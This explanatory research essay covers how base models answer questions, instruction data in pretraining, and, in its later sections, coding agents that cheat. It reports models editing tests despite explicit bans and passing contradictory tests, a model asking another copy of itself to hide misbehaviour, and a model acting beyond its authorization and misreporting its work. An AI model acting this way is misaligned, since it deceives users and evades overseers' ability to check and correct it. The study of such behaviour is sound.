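Studies of tuning usually use the base model as the baseline. GPT-3 suited this role because it often extended a request instead of answering it, but some newer base models rarely do this with questions. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measured how often six newer base models answer when the prompt contains only a question. The paper studies the method behind DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which skips SFT and applies reinforcement learning directly to a base model. This method works only if the base model sometimes gives a correct answer that training can reward.

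### How often they answer

The researchers used 500 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. They first gave each model the bare question, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether the output tried to answer it, even wrongly or incompletely, or just continued the text. They then repeated the test with two templates. The R1 template introduces a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a user's question before answering. The Qwen-Math template uses chat markers and asks for step-by-step reasoning.

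| Base model | Answer rate, bare question | Effect of templates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B and 7B | 100% | No improvement possible |
| Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-Math 7B | Below 100% | R1 template raised the rate |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base, 685B | Lowest of the six | R1 template raised the rate |

Size does not explain these differences, since the smallest model answered every question and the largest answered the fewest. Liu and colleagues call DeepSeek-V3-Base "a nearly pure base model". The 2020 contrast therefore still holds for some base models but not others, at least on this kind of question.

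With the R1 template, even DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote solutions containing "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking". Many people had attributed such remarks in R1-Zero to reinforcement learning.

Mathematics problems are an easy test of whether a model will answer. Textbooks and websites often print a solution right after a problem, so continuing the document can mean answering the question. The judge also accepted attempted answers accompanied by irrelevant text, so a rate of 100% does not mean that the models stopped after answering. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on ten base models, also reports that Qwen2.5 base models already follow instructions well and may not be representative of base models.

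### Templates that lower accuracy

The two Qwen2.5-Math base models did best when given only the question, whereas worked examples and careful layouts had helped GPT-3 greatly. The table shows each base model's average accuracy on five mathematics tests and how far it trailed its official tuned version. The tuned versions scored 39.8% at the smaller size and 45.1% at the larger.

| Prompt for the base model | 1.5B, accuracy | 1.5B, gap to tuned | 7B, accuracy | 7B, gap to tuned |
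|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 template | 7.9 | 31.9 | 0.0 | 45.1 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 21.3 |
| Qwen-Math template | 24.2 | 15.6 | 26.5 | 18.6 |
| Bare question | 33.1 | 6.7 | 38.2 | 6.9 |

Tuning seems to add either 7 or 45 points to the larger model's score, depending on the prompt. The score of zero cannot be due to a lack of mathematical ability, because the same model solved 69.0% of MATH500, one of the five tests, when given only the questions.

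Liu and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to the 1.5-billion-parameter model with each of the two templates and with no template. Given suitable training questions, all three versions reached about 40%. This was a gain of about 32 points with the R1 template and about 7 points with no template. Most of the larger gain came from recovering an ability that the template had suppressed.

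### Instruction data in pretraining

Qwen2.5-Math base models may do best with no template because of their pretraining data, which Liu and colleagues note included question-and-answer pairs from a chat model. They suspect that the developers joined each question directly to its answer and trained on the result as ordinary text. Such training differs from SFT mainly in that it does not mask the question. If they are right, these "base" models have already had a form of SFT, with no template between question and answer.

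To test the value of such data, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B on a mathematics dataset and then on joined questions and answers. After reinforcement learning, this model averaged 20.7% on the five tests, compared with 14.8% for a version trained without the joined pairs and 6.8% for one trained on neither dataset. Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on both had the lowest score of the three, 0.14%. The reinforcement learning used the R1 template, so this low score may come from the same mismatch that reduced Qwen2.5-Math 7B to zero. The experiment shows that joined pairs can prepare a model for reinforcement learning. It is weaker evidence that they cause a model to answer bare questions, because the researchers report no answer rate for the Llama models they trained this way.

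The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data of its OLMo models, so outsiders can see what the models train on and when. The models go through ordinary pretraining and then a shorter stage called midtraining, which uses selected data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' paper, places this data in the "annealing phase" of pretraining, when the learning rate falls toward zero. According to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the midtraining collection includes 17.0 billion tokens of FLAN, the benchmark tasks that Google rewrote as instructions. *OLMoTrace* (2025) reports 4,575 billion tokens in the pretraining data of the 32-billion-parameter model and 1.6 billion in all of its post-training data. The instruction data available before tuning was thus about ten times as large as all the post-training data, although each model trained on a sample of the midtraining collection.

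The next generation went further. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists these sources among the 100 billion tokens of its midtraining mix:

| Source | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN | 5.0 billion | 14.8 million |
| Tülu 3 SFT data | 1.1 billion | 1.45 million |
| Eight sets of synthetic reasoning data | 7.9 billion | 2.9 million |

The Olmo 3 base model trained on Tülu 3 data, which Tülu 3's developers had assembled for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Together, Tülu 3 and FLAN supplied over 16 million instruction documents, more than a thousand times the number of prompts in InstructGPT's SFT stage.

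Instruction data can have a large effect even when it is a small share of the training data. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 bare questions, of which 900 are followed by another question and 100 by an answer. A model that matches these frequencies will answer a bare question 10% of the time. If developers add 4,000 questions that all have answers, the rate rises to 4,100 in 5,000, or 82%. The addition may still be tiny compared with the corpus, since most web pages contain no bare questions. Data used late in training may also have more influence than its share suggests, because little training follows to weaken its effect.

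Another proposed cause is the chatbot conversations that people have posted online since the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In these transcripts a reply follows a request, so training on them should make a model more likely to answer. But the studies of Qwen and OLMo do not measure how much of this text the models were trained on or how much it changed their behavior. For now, the deliberate additions to the training data are the better-documented explanation.

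### Models trained on old text

Some researchers train models only on text from before a chosen year, which should keep out all chatbot conversations. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) presents TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on texts published between 1700 and 1913. Library books make up about 98% of its corpus.

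Both teams avoided ready-made instruction data, which would have introduced modern facts and style. Levine and colleagues drew their first instructions and responses from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. Luo and colleagues built every response from a historical passage, and a program rejected any response that used words not in the passage, apart from common function words. Claude Opus wrote the matching instructions for a small training set modeled on LIMA's, and people reviewed them. A tuned copy of TypewriterLM wrote the instructions for a larger set of 287,860 examples.

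Luo and colleagues then asked each model whether it knew about a historical event and, if so, to explain the event and give its year. The relaxed standard required an answer to add correct information to the description in the question, and the strict standard also required the right year. This table shows the percentage of correct answers about events before each model's cutoff.

| Model | Strict, base | Strict, tuned | Relaxed, base | Relaxed, tuned |
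|---|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 2.9 | 34.5 | 8.8 | 53.3 |
| TypewriterLM, 287,860 examples | 0.9 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 20.3 |
| TypewriterLM, 1,030 examples | 0.9 | 3.6 | 6.1 | 20.5 |

For models trained without assistant dialogue, the gap between the base and tuned versions is still very large. Most of TypewriterLM's improvement is probably elicitation of knowledge the base model already had. After tuning on 1,030 examples, it gave correct information about roughly 80 more of the 576 events than its base model did, and such a small training set is very unlikely to have taught it about that many events by chance.

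talkie's improvement is harder to interpret, because its later tuning involved modern models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its responses during preference training, and the last stage used conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this feedback made talkie's behavior less true to its period. A smaller version of talkie came out of the process speaking in the style of online lists.

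The recall test also does not separate outputs that continued the text from failed attempts to answer, so it gives no answer rate. Its questions are in modern English, which may put these models at a disadvantage. When Luo and colleagues rewrote part of HellaSwag in nineteenth-century style, the TypewriterLM base model's accuracy rose from 36.2% to 40.0%, while the Qwen3 4B base model's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%.

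Old text also contains some questions and answers. TypewriterLM's corpus includes court proceedings and parliamentary debates, and its tuning data drew on catechisms, which teach religious doctrine through questions and answers. The corpus has no examples of an assistant answering whatever a stranger types.

Worked examples can still steer such a model. With a few Python programs in its prompt, talkie completed the decoding function for a simple cipher by changing a plus sign in the encoding function to a minus sign. The correct programs from such models were all either one line long or small changes to the examples, but they show that in-context learning does not depend on instruction data.

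### Comparing base and tuned models

"Base model" used to describe how developers had trained a model, but now it often means the version they release before post-training, whatever the earlier stages contained. *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, for instance, lists both the pretraining and the midtraining collections as base data. ZenML's *Evolution of Base Models from Web-Scale Pre-training to RL-Ready Priors* summarizes a talk in which Arcee AI's head of pretraining contrasted recent models that avoid synthetic data with others that put a lot of post-training data into pretraining.

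This change affects what a comparison measures. Let a be a model's score after pretraining on ordinary text, b its score after midtraining and c its score after tuning. Then

$$c - a = (b - a) + (c - b)$$

Comparing a released base model with its tuned version leaves out the effect of any instruction data already used to train the base model. Suppose a hypothetical model's answer rate would be 10% without instruction data, 70% as the released base model, and 98% after tuning. Instruction data would have raised the rate by 88 points in total, but the published difference would be 28 points.

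Comparisons that use OLMo 2 probably understate the total effect of instruction data, because its base models may have already trained on instructions. In Yu and colleagues' test of explanations, the largest OLMo 2 base model beat its SFT version, which is less surprising if the base model had seen such data. The same base model's 75.5% on their implicature test shows that a model can perform well without a separate tuning stage, but not that ordinary text alone is enough. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-3 with InstructGPT is less likely to have this problem, because GPT-3's web data predates ChatGPT.

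OLMo 2's midtraining included instruction data, but in the empathy condition of *When Empathy Misses the Goal*, the 7-billion-parameter base model often continued the text until SFT trained it to answer. FLAN's short, explicit instructions give a model little practice at replying to someone in distress. The value of b can be close to c for school problems and close to a for other messages.

An unsuitable prompt instead exaggerates what tuning adds, as the R1 template did for Qwen2.5-Math. Both errors can occur in the same study, so a published gap between base and tuned models may be too large or too small.

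### Beyond answering a question

A high answer rate is weak evidence that a model will follow an unusual instruction. The question "What is 17 times 23?" has an obvious next step in almost any document, but a request to explain the calculation in exactly three sentences without using the letter "e" has none, and a model could give the right product while ignoring both limits. Other requests leave requirements unstated. A parent who asks for a frog story for a four-year-old at bedtime may not say that it shouldn't be frightening, and a judge who counts any attempt as an answer will give a frightening story full credit.

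Results from the historical models suggest that answering takes less training than following explicit limits. TypewriterLM did equally well on relaxed recall with 1,030 training examples and with 287,860. On IFEval, whose instructions software can check, the version trained on 1,030 examples did significantly worse than tuned talkie on all four measures, while the version trained on the larger set did significantly worse on only one. Even tuned talkie satisfied only 22.6% of the individual instructions under strict scoring. Luo and colleagues report no IFEval scores for the base models, so how much tuning improved them is unknown.

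A controlled experiment would follow one model from the end of ordinary pretraining through midtraining, SFT and preference training. OLMo 2's developers have already released much of the material, including thousands of checkpoints. The experiment would also need a second midtraining run that replaces the instruction data with ordinary text on the same subjects, followed by the same tuning. Without this comparison, a gain from practice at answering would be hard to separate from a gain in knowledge.

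The effect of chatbot transcripts in training data needs a separate test, for example by comparing models trained on web pages collected before and after ChatGPT's release. Levine and colleagues trained a twin of talkie on modern web text, with the same architecture and amount of computation, and compared the two models on language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. Testing how well both follow instructions before and after the same tuning would be informative, although their training texts differ in much more than the presence of chatbot transcripts.

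At every stage, the researchers would try several prompts, including the bare request, and choose the one that worked best on questions outside the test. They would let the model write freely and score separately whether it attempted the task, stopped when finished, gave a correct answer and obeyed any stated limits. For requests that leave something unsaid, they would write pairs of requests that differ in one clue, such as a child's age, and check whether the response changes as the person asking would want.

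## Coding agents that depart from a request they understand

A coding agent is a language model that works on a programming task over many steps, reading files, running commands and editing code until it submits a result. Software then usually tests the result. Tests check only part of what a user wants, so a program can pass them without doing the job. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, uses the word "cheating" when a model raises its score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task forbids, whatever the motive.

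An agent that cheats usually treats the prompt as a task, unlike GPT-3 when it extended a story request with more requests. The agent may also break the literal instruction, whereas the model that wrote the heron story followed its instruction too literally. If the parent had written that no animal may get hurt, and the model had written the heron story even though it could tell that the story broke this rule, it would have departed from a request it understood.

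In the notation of the first section, a model can get the document type d and the reading r right and still produce an output y that does not do what r requires. This also happens when the model lacks the necessary skill, so a study has to distinguish departures from failures caused by lack of skill.

### Early reports about o3

In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and other leading models were cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) cites this report.

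*Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a one-week project for a course on AI safety, repeated one of these tasks with o3. A language model judge flagged all 10 runs as cheating. Clearer instructions did not help, but an instruction with more detail about the situation reduced the count to 3 of 10. If that instruction had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. The project also found signs that o3 recognized the task as an evaluation. A model that takes a prompt for a test may infer that the person who wrote it wants the highest score, in which case it would be misreading the request rather than departing from it.

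Models other than o3 also behave this way. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that every frontier model tested exploited the wording or scoring of tasks across a suite of eight settings, some of which involved no programming. Grok 4, a model from xAI, had the highest rates.

### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong and colleagues measured how often models cheat on coding tasks by making honest success impossible. They took 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects, and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles. They then used Claude Sonnet 4 to alter the tests in two ways. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong result. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results from the same input. A model that passes must have violated the written description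 of the task, so its pass rate is its cheating rate. On an ordinary task, someone would have to inspect a successful run to find out whether the model cheated.

The instructions told the model to implement the description and, in capitals, not to modify the tests. The strictest version added an instruction to stop if it found a flawed test, and "Do NOT try to carve out the code to pass the tests." Even then, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. It cheated on 2.9% of the one-off puzzles (3 of 103).

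The conflicting tasks give better evidence that a model knowingly departed from the request. When a single test contradicts the description, the model may conclude that the test corrects it. In one case, the task was to make a database tool use the current names of two settings, but the altered test expected an outdated name. Claude Opus 4.1 kept the outdated name and cited backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. Such a misunderstanding is less likely when two tests contradict each other, because no ordinary program gives two different results for the same input.

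The prompt's wording had a very large effect on the conflicting puzzles. GPT-5 and o3 cheated on more than 85% of them when the prompt said to follow the description "and pass all tests". That request contradicts itself, so a model could not obey all of it, but the rates stayed above 85% when the researchers removed the words about passing all tests. With the strictest wording, GPT-5 cheated on 1% and o3 on 33%. Telling the model what to do when a test and the description disagree reduced the cheating.

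On the repair tasks, a similar change helped much less. The table shows cheating rates on the conflicting version, in percent.

| Instructions | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser wording | 66 | | 55 |
| Strict wording | 54 | 49 | 50 |
| Strict wording and a way to stop | 9 | 12 | |

With 349 tasks, the 12-point drop for GPT-5 is too large to be chance, but the 5-point drop for Claude Opus 4.1 could be. In the experiment in the last row, a model could end the run by submitting a phrase to request human help. This option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the two OpenAI models.

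The strict wording told models to stop, but the software kept them going for a fixed number of turns and reported every failed test. The prompt also advised them to analyze failures and try again. Some of the 54% may therefore reflect mixed signals about whether stopping was acceptable. GPT-5 still cheated on 9% of the tasks, about 31 of 349, when it had an easy way to stop.

Models also differed in which instruction they broke. At least 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder on the conflicting repair tasks involved changing the tests, despite an explicit ban. GPT-5 and o3 more often left the tests alone and broke the broader instruction to follow the description.

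### Tests that a model may see but not use

Ben Sghaier, Delcourt and Sahraoui (2025), in *Artificial or Just Artful?*, created a different conflict. They gave five models 148 hard Python tasks, sometimes with the tests in the prompt. In one condition, the prompt introduced the tests with "You must NOT use them to write your code". The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved in one attempt.

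| Model | No tests | Tests shown | Tests shown, use forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion parameters | 24.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Phi-4, 14 billion | 23.6 | 54.7 | 56.8 |
| OpenCoder, 8 billion | 17.6 | 37.8 | 38.5 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | 15.5 | 37.2 | 37.8 |
| GPT5-nano | 24.4 | 49.2 | 52.4 |

Qwen2.5-Coder kept 97% of its gain from seeing the tests despite the ban, and the other four models did slightly better with the ban than without it. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude that models routinely override explicit prohibitions.

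They inferred this from pass rates rather than counting the runs that broke the rule, which would be hard because the rule is vague. One task asked for data from "a given URL or local file". Without tests, every model assumed that a local file would come as an ordinary path, but with tests, the models switched to the form of address that the tests used. Even a programmer trying to obey the rule would find it hard to forget what those tests revealed.

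The ban changed what at least three models wrote. Ministral's programs differed from its no-test versions by an average of 41 added or deleted lines when it was allowed to use the tests, and by 18 when it was forbidden to. Programs by Phi-4 and Qwen2.5-Coder also changed significantly less under the ban, while GPT5-nano's showed no significant difference. The tests still improved the three models' accuracy under the ban, but this is weaker evidence of a departure than the impossible tasks provide, because a model could have tried to comply and been influenced by the tests anyway.

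### GPT-5 under the Codex definition

Under the Codex paper's definition, a model is intent misaligned only if it can give the output the user wants and can tell when the user wants it. In the conflicting repair tasks with the strict wording, the user wants the model to stop at the contradiction without working around it. On 54% of these tasks, GPT-5 instead produced output that passed the tests.

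The second condition has better support here than it had for Codex in 2021, when it rested on an assumption about what fine-tuning could teach the model. Without further training, GPT-5 cheated on only 1 of the 103 conflicting puzzles when given nearly the same strict wording, so the wording was clear enough for it to act on. GPT-5 might have overlooked a contradiction in a large software project, but passing two incompatible tests by accident is unlikely.

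Two gaps remain in this step. The strict wording makes the user's wish explicit, which is easier to follow than a wish the model has to infer. The experiment also has no users who want B, such as someone who knows about the contradiction and needs a passing result for a demonstration. Without them, a low cheating rate could come from either general caution or distinguishing between users.

The evidence for the first condition is no stronger than it was in 2021, when the tests confirmed that Codex could write the better program. GPT-5's drop to 9% shows that it can refrain from cheating, but the cheating rate counts only runs that pass the tests. In a run that does not pass, the model may have stopped at the contradiction, which would be output A, or it may have kept trying to get around the contradiction and failed.

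Researchers can also ask a model after a run whether its conduct matched what the user intended. An answer of no supports the second condition, since it shows that the model can classify the conduct correctly. It does not show that the model made this judgment while it worked, or that the judgment guided its actions, because the question draws attention to the issue and the model answers by reading a record of the run, much as it would read another model's record. Researchers could check this by asking the model, before the task begins, which of several courses of action the user would accept. They could also compare how well the model judges its own runs and those of other models. If it did equally well on both, its judgments of its own runs would give no special evidence of how it had made its choices.

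### Ability, wording and reward

Lack of ability does not explain the ImpossibleBench results well. No model could pass honestly, but a weak model could fail without cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and models cheated more on repair tasks whose original versions were easy. Zhong and colleagues suggest that an agent may need more time to understand the code in a hard task, even if its only goal is to cheat. Failure does seem to encourage cheating, though. When models could submit several times, with feedback after each attempt, the average cheating rate on the conflicting repair tasks rose from 33% to 38%.

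Unclear instructions explain much more, as the fall from over 85% to 1% on the puzzles shows. *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark of cheating on programming problems, also found much higher rates on ambiguous problems. But it identified only nine such problems, and some had completely arbitrary expected answers, so a model could hardly pass honestly even if it recognized the ambiguity. The result therefore mixes unclear requests with impossible ones. GPT-5 still cheated on half of the conflicting repair tasks despite their clear wording.

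The remaining explanation is reinforcement learning on test scores, which many developers now apply after instruction tuning. If the reward depends only on passing, an exploit that passes earns the same reward as an honest solution. The formula for ideal training in the InstructGPT section would then multiply the probabilities of both by the same factor. This table uses invented probabilities and a factor of 100 for any pass.

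| Task | Output | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Honest pass | 0.600 | 0.977 |
| | Exploit | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| | Failure | 0.390 | 0.006 |
| Hard | Honest pass | 0.001 | 0.048 |
| | Exploit | 0.010 | 0.479 |
| | Failure | 0.989 | 0.473 |

The exploit starts at 1% of outputs on both tasks. Training makes it the most common output on the hard task, but it stays rare on the easy one because nearly all the increase in probability goes to honest solutions that pass the tests. A model trained on many hard tasks could learn to look for exploits while still reading every instruction correctly. The finding that models cheated more on tasks that were originally easy does not contradict this, because the altered tests had made all of them impossible.

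Some evidence suggests that the habit spreads beyond the training tasks. Zhong and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Denison and others in which models trained on simple tasks with exploitable rewards sometimes tampered with their own reward in more complex ones. Zhong and colleagues also found that most models cheated more when they had more tools, and suspect that developers train models mostly in such settings. GPT-4.1, which does not produce long reasoning before it answers, cheated in only 13 runs on the conflicting repair tasks with two sets of tools, or about 2% if it attempted every task once with each set.

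This evidence is all indirect. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the rewards they use, and GPT-4.1 differs from GPT-5 in ability as well as training. Newer Claude models also cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7, so further training does not always make the problem worse. To isolate the cause, researchers would need to train two copies of the same instruction-tuned model, rewarding one for any pass and the other only for passes that a careful reviewer had approved.

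An easier remedy is to have another model check for cheating and to withhold the reward when it finds any. On the repair tasks, Claude Opus 4 detected between 57% and 65% of the cheating runs that Zhong and colleagues showed it. Training with such a monitor would still reward more than a third of the exploits, and the kinds it missed would become more common.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra

In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation for the model.

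METR was trying to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the model's cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
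| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | |

The methods give different results because they treat cheating differently. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a task, with two honest successes, three honest failures and five cheating attempts. Its success rate is 20% if cheating attempts count as failures, 40% if they are excluded and 70% if they count as successes. METR does not consider any of the three estimates for Sol robust.

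METR marked every attempt at several of the long tasks as cheating, so discarding those attempts left no data for these tasks. Nobody can tell from those runs whether Sol could have done the work honestly, so it is unclear whether the first condition of the Codex definition was met on the tasks where the cheating was most consistent. METR adds that its prompts and the exact wording of the tasks may affect the rate of cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, although METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

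OpenAI also told METR about incidents during its internal use of Sol, including some in which Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehavior. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt conduct. METR would worry more about a later model that showed much less of this conduct, because that model might have learned to avoid detection.

Three months later, OpenAI scrapped a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, over concerns that researchers raised during internal testing, according to a September 28 Wall Street Journal report relayed in CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes a statement from Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within scope and authorization,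 or for how it told users about its work.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* describes the two problems in more detail. GPT-6.1 Astra went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about what it had or had not done. Both problems were worse than in the model's predecessor.

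The first problem may be partly a failure to understand what the user wants, since users seldom list everything an agent must not touch. The second is harder to explain that way, because a user who asks for a report on the work plainly wants a true one, and the agent normally has a record of what it did. OpenAI has not published the prompts or failure rates behind its decision, so outsiders cannot apply the two conditions to either problem.

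Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Rewarding a model for finishing tasks would encourage overreach as well as the persistence OpenAI wanted, unless the scoring also accounted for how the model finished them.
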